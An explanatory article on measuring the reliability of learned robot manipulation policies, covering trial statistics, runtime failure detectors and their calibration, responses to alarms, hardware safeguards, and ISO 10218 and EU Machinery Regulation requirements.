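Real-robot tests often stop at 10 or 20 trials. *X2Real* (2026) cites the limited number of robots and test environments as one reason. Simulated tests can be larger, but *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), which follows the LIBERO-PRO protocol, still uses 200 episodes per entry in its results table. With that many episodes, two equally good policies could easily score three points apart.

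A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing a 99.999% success rate, the goal given in the NIST insertion study, would take about 300,000 such trials, or 208 days at one insertion a minute.

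An industrial user may care more about the time between failures. At one insertion a minute, that study's 99.8% success rate would mean a failure about every eight hours.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose a team runs 300 trials without a failure, 30 from each of 10 starting layouts. If the layout alone determines whether the policy succeeds, the team has made only 10 independent observations, and the true failure rate over all possible layouts could be as high as 26% instead of 1%. Sharing a camera calibration, a batch of parts or a worn gripper pad can also make trials dependent.

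Chen and colleagues ran the real-robot tests three times for each of three policies, and the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. The measurement is therefore repeatable, but their software restores the same starting layouts each time, so the small spread doesn't show how the policies would do from other layouts. Each policy was also trained only once per robot, and a different random seed might have produced a better or worse one.

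### Failures that count the same

As in the espresso task, a success rate counts every failure equally. Suppose one policy fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts, each time leaving the cube on the table, and each failure costs €1 of someone's time. Another policy fails in 10 of 1,000, but one of those failures breaks a €2,000 gripper. The second policy has the higher success rate, and its failures cost about 40 times as much in total.

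In the RoboDojo tests, the DM0 policy succeeded in none of its 180 real-world trials, the same result as a robot that never moves. But DM0 often moved erratically, and its operators had to watch it closely or intervene. Chen and colleagues also saw shaking, oscillating arms and unstable contact from several other policies. In simulation such motion may only lower the score, but on hardware it can damage the robot or its surroundings.

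*RoboLab* (2026) argues that overlap between training and test scenes makes high success rates trivial to achieve. It offers 120 simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, grouped by whether they test vision, procedures or relations between objects. Separate results for such groups are more useful than one average because users can check the conditions that resemble their intended workplace. For example, a poor result with moved cameras may not matter if the workplace camera is fixed to the robot's frame.

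The choice of tasks can also determine which policy comes first. RoboDojo's simulated tasks fall into five groups, and the overall success rate is the average of the five. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA leads with 8.8%, ahead of Spatial Forcing with 8.0%. Without the group of tasks in which the robot has to remember something it can no longer see, Spatial Forcing would lead with 9.0% against 8.0%. X-VLA beats both on the precision tasks.

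The real-robot results depend even more on a few tasks. InternVLA-A1 ranked second among the ten policies that Chen and colleagues tested on real robots, but eighth among the same ten in simulation. Part of this difference may reflect the selection of tasks, since the real tasks were not copies of the simulated ones. All 13 of InternVLA-A1's real-robot successes came from three of the 18 tasks, and seven came from stacking bowls. Without that task, its success rate would fall from 7.2% to 3.5%.

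## What limits harm when a deployed policy fails?

In the RoboDojo tests, operators watched the erratic DM0 policy closely or stepped in. A robot in regular use can't depend on someone watching every attempt. Software can monitor the policy and raise an alarm when an attempt seems to be failing. Separate safety equipment can limit the arm's speed and force, regardless of what the policy does.

### Signals of a failing attempt

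A runtime failure detector computes a score throughout an episode and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score can be computed from the policy's internal features. In a VLA, these are the numbers the network computes from the images and the instruction before it outputs an action. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed episodes from several tasks to turn these features into a failure score. People label only whether each episode succeeded, not when it went wrong. The extra network takes less than a millisecond per decision.

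Disagreement between sampled actions is another signal. Many policies are partly random, so software can draw several actions for the same camera image and measure how much they differ. Variance can be high even when the policy is working. If the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left about as often as on the right, the samples form two tight groups far apart, and either route works. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure entropy, which stays low for a few tight groups and rises when the samples scatter. In SAFE's tests, drawing ten samples instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

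A detector can also look for unfamiliar observations. In random network distillation, one network with fixed random weights turns each observation into numbers, and a second network is trained on successful episodes to reproduce those numbers. The second network's error is low on familiar scenes and higher on new ones. This method needs no recorded failures, but a new tablecloth can raise the error even if the policy can still complete the task.

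A value function can also predict failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, from a Toyota Research Institute team, not the FLORA team) mentions an earlier method by Gokmen and colleagues that trains a value function alongside a cloned policy. A detector could raise an alarm if the predicted number of remaining steps rises during an attempt, as it did when the espresso robot fumbled the portafilter in the RECAP example. A policy trained with an actor-critic method already has a value function, although its estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

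Some failures barely affect these signals. For example, an arm that steadily opens the wrong drawer may produce consistent actions in a familiar scene. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor, Sentinel, that addresses this by combining a check for erratic actions with a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. The vision-language model can make the same mistakes as a learned reward, and Sentinel raises an alarm if either check does, so false alarms can add up.

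Most failure detectors score what has already happened. *ReAP* (2026) also scores the actions that the policy proposes, before the arm carries them out. Its training target is 0 throughout a successful episode and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so people don't have to mark when each failure began. But the score partly reflects elapsed time. If the arm drops a cube at step 10 of a failed 50-step episode, the target is only about 0.2 then.

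These detectors also depend on the team's definition of success. If the calibration episodes include successes in which the arm slammed the cube down, the detector treats slamming as normal.

### How well detectors work

SAFE's real-robot test used a Franka arm controlled by a VLA called π0-FAST, with 30 successful and 30 failed episodes for each of 13 tasks. The better version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.868 (0.5 is chance) on tasks from its training set. On three tasks held out of training, it reached 0.642, compared with 0.603 for the best competing method. The held-out result matters more because a VLA is supposed to handle new tasks.

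Episode length can inflate a failure detector's measured accuracy. In the LIBERO simulator, successful episodes end early and failed ones run to the time limit, so a detector could score perfectly just by counting steps. SAFE's comparison removes this advantage by scoring every episode of a task at the length of the shortest one. In one of its simulated tests, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after a single time step. It presumably recognised difficult starting scenes, since the robot had hardly moved.

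Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect, a failure detector trained only on successful runs, on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Both figures use whichever score worked best in each setting, which an operator would not know in advance.

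Römer and colleagues' method raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions are uncertain. They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, instead train a model of what the camera should show shortly after a given set of actions, and score how far the real image departs from that. They tested it on two simulated and two real surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle.

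| Detector | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, most sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| Römer and colleagues, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 s after the failure began |

The two teams used different tasks and policies, so the table is not a ranking of their methods. Huang and colleagues also caused 230 of their 320 failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper or freezing the camera image, and these may be easier to detect than natural failures. On average over four training runs, their method caught 93.4% of failures and wrongly flagged 4.7% of successes.

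How useful an alarm is depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 episodes. At the rates in the top row, the detector catches about 9 of the 10 failures but also flags about 32 successes, so fewer than one alarm in four is real. At the rates in the bottom row, about four alarms in five are real.

An alarm delayed by 0.98 seconds may save the rest of the episode, but it comes too late to prevent the first impact, because an arm moving at 0.1 m/s travels almost 10 cm in that time.

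Almost all of this evidence comes from policies that learned by imitation. Römer and colleagues name reinforcement learning as future work.

### Choosing the threshold

Conformal calibration turns a target false-alarm rate into a threshold. The team runs the policy until it has $N$ successful episodes and records the highest score in each. Huang and colleagues sort these peak scores from smallest to largest and choose the one at rank

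$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful episodes and a 5% target, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The next successful episode brings the total to 100. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, its peak score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% probability. Because the calculation uses peak scores, this is the probability of at least one alarm during the episode.

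The bound applies only to successful episodes. Römer and colleagues point out that it does not limit how many failures the detector misses. If the detector's score stayed below the threshold in every failing episode, the detector would catch none of them and still meet its 5% target. The bound also does not limit the share of alarms that are false. If a policy succeeds in 99 of 100 episodes, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about five false alarms and at most one real one.

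The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one set of 99 episodes, the true rate can plausibly lie between about 1.6% and 10%. Smaller sets also limit how low the target can be set. Römer and colleagues had 10 successful episodes for each real task, and the lowest target that the rank formula can support with 10 episodes is 1/11, or about 9%.

A single threshold works badly if scores normally rise during an episode, as they do when the software adds them up. SAFE and FAIL-Detect therefore use a threshold that changes with time and calibrate the whole curve. Some time-varying thresholds have no guarantee, however. For example, the proof by Römer and colleagues does not cover their sensitive setting, which flagged 35% of successes.

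### Why the guarantee fails when conditions change

The ranking argument assumes that the new episode comes from the same conditions as the calibration episodes. Suppose successful episodes normally peak between 0.2 and 0.6, failures peak near 0.8, and the threshold is 0.55. If a new lamp raises every score by 0.3, most successes will trigger the alarm. If it instead lowers every score by 0.3, failures will peak near 0.5 and the detector will miss them. An operator needs the alarm most after such a change, because the policy is also more likely to fail.

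Xu and colleagues observed the increase in false alarms on their real robots. They set thresholds under normal conditions, then either started the towel crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula or gave a green towel to a policy that had only seen white and grey ones. At times, the detectors flagged most episodes, including nearly all the successes. Some of these successes were slow or jerky, so a few of the alarms may have been reasonable. New thresholds based on successes under the changed conditions worked better, but they required 17 to 20 such episodes, during which the robot would have had no reliable alarm.

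SAFE's experiments set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the target on three of the five benchmarks. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment, and adds that measurements from a working robot are correlated over time.

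A team can prepare for some changes by including them in the calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) run the policy with added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions, then use those episodes to train and calibrate a SAFE detector. The detector's F1 score is high only if it catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. On a real arm under changed conditions, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for one policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 for another.

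For the second policy, however, an alarm that sounded in every episode would have scored 0.73. The published scores are averages over nine alarm settings, some of them very strict, so one well-chosen setting might do better. Still, the comparison shows that such detectors are far from dependable under new conditions. The method also requires the team to guess which changes will occur.

### What should follow an alarm

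After an alarm, the robot can stop, retreat, try again or call a person. Whether stopping is safe depends on what the arm is doing.

| Situation | If the arm stops | Usually better |
|---|---|---|
| The empty gripper has missed the cube | Nothing happens | Back away and retry |
| A heavy part is slipping from the fingers | The part falls | Lower it onto the table |
| A plug is stuck halfway into a socket | The plug stays under strain | Reduce the force and call a person |
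| The gripper has pinned someone's hand to the table | The hand stays pinned | Release the pressure and move away |

"Stop" needs a precise definition because a stopped arm can keep pressing on a pinned hand. Suppose the compliant controller described earlier, with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, has a target position 5 cm below the hand. If the software freezes the target, the arm keeps pressing with 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 N. Cutting motor power may not free the hand either, because the joint brakes lock the arm in place. For this reason, the robot standard ISO 10218 has long required a way to move the joints without drive power in an emergency.

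An emergency stop can also create a hazard if it cuts power to a vacuum gripper, because the part can drop. Engineers can choose a gripper that keeps its hold without power, but then the stop won't release a finger trapped in it.

Retreating can cause damage as well, for example by dragging a half-inserted plug sideways. Reversing the recent path, as Pham and colleagues' arm did between episodes, is safer if nothing has moved into that path. Each retry brings another chance of damage, so the software should limit the number of attempts. A retry after a false alarm can also undo finished work, such as a cube already placed on its block.

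Calling a person is the most flexible response, but false alarms soon use up that person's time. Suppose a robot makes one attempt a minute, succeeds 90% of the time, and each alarm takes two minutes to handle. At the most sensitive rates in the earlier table, the robot would raise about 24 alarms an hour and occupy someone for 49 minutes. At Huang and colleagues' rates, it would raise about seven alarms an hour and occupy someone for 14 minutes. The robot must also be able to wait safely until the person arrives.

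### Protection that does not depend on the policy

A learned detector can miss a failure or react too late, so people near the robot need protection that works without it. Abbas and colleagues list industrial safety controllers, relays, emergency stops and scanners as the established safeguards. These devices monitor the arm's actual position, speed or surroundings and can halt it whatever command the policy sends. By contrast, the speed penalty in Abbas and colleagues' reward did not keep their real arm below the speed limit.

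A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a safety device detects a problem, such as a person stepping through a light curtain. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. Some stops cut power to the motors immediately, while others use the motors to brake the arm in a controlled way, then either cut the power or leave it on.

Speed and separation monitoring lets people and the robot share a space without touching. The system measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the arm before the gap becomes too small. In simplified form, the distance needed is

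$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's, $T_r$ the system's reaction time, $T_s$ the stopping time, $B$ the braking distance and $C$ a margin for measurement errors and an outstretched arm. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s and an arm moving at 0.5 m/s that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. With steady braking and a margin of 20 cm, the distance is

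$$0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.20 \approx 0.97 \text{ m}.$$

Two thirds of it comes from the person's own movement, so a shorter stopping time helps more than the robot's speed alone would suggest.

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below levels that injure people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives a limit of 140 N for a hand clamped against a surface and twice that for a brief impact. It also limits pressure, because a sharp edge can injure with little force. These limits don't protect the objects the robot handles. The buckle in Noseworthy and colleagues' tests closed at about 15 N, and an arm could crush many delicate parts at forces far below the limit for a hand.

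### What the rules cover

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. The company that builds the application must assess and reduce the application's risks. The new edition states which safety functions a robot needs and how dependable they must be, which the 2011 edition often left implicit. It also introduces robot classes, each with its own requirements, and covers cybersecurity where tampering could affect safety.

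The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the rules for collaborative robots that were previously published separately in ISO/TS 15066, including those for speed and separation monitoring and for power and force limiting. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots because an arm that is harmless with a padded gripper can be dangerous with a knife.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the legal duties come from the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January 2027, but a correction in July 2023 changed it.

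Annex I of the regulation lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It also lists machinery with such systems built in, but only in respect of those systems. The manufacturer cannot assess these alone and must involve an independent notified body. It is open to interpretation how far "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale.

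Whether the entry covers a robot arm's learned software depends largely on the words "ensuring safety functions." If a learned policy only chooses how to stack cubes, and conventional scanners and force limits protect people, the policy performs no safety function and the entry does not cover it. A learned failure detector that only prevents wasted parts probably isn't covered either. The entry could apply if the manufacturer relies on the same detector to stop the arm before it hits someone.

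ISO 10218 and the EU's CE mark concern the safety of the machine and do not certify that its policy can do its task. A robot system can therefore meet the standard and carry the mark while its policy fails half the time. Retraining the policy may still require a new risk assessment, for example if the arm now approaches from a side where people stand.

### Who deals with the remaining failures

In *The 2 a.m. problem*, Buntz (2026) interviewed Thomas Brown, an engineering director at the contract manufacturer Jabil. Brown considers 80% reliability straightforward and 99.9% "exponentially more difficult", and asks what happens when a robot breaks down at two in the morning. He thinks a company that sells a robot must also supply the means to service and maintain it. He says deployments have succeeded where companies can standardise the surroundings, as in warehouses and factories, and where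 motions are repeated with little variation. Standardisation leaves fewer unfamiliar situations for a detector to recognise.

The choice of job can limit the harm a failure causes. In one of its own deployments, Jabil uses a fleet of robotic test cells to check new software in parallel for financial technology customers. If one cell stops, the others can presumably continue, and the main loss is a delayed test. Brown does not say whether these robots use learned policies or who pays when they fail.

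The cost of the remaining failures depends on how many there are and who has to be available to fix them. Suppose a robot makes one attempt a minute and each failure takes a technician three minutes to fix. At 80% reliability, the 12 failures an hour take up 36 minutes of the technician's time. At 99.9%, there is one failure about every 17 hours, so the work is negligible, but someone still has to be on call all night. Otherwise, a failure at night leaves the robot idle until morning. The factory bears that loss unless the contract guarantees uptime.

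Physical Intelligence operated its own robot in its 13-hour espresso run and presumably absorbed the costs of any failures itself. A customer who buys the same robot would need to know how many failures to expect, how long each takes to clear and who will come to clear it.
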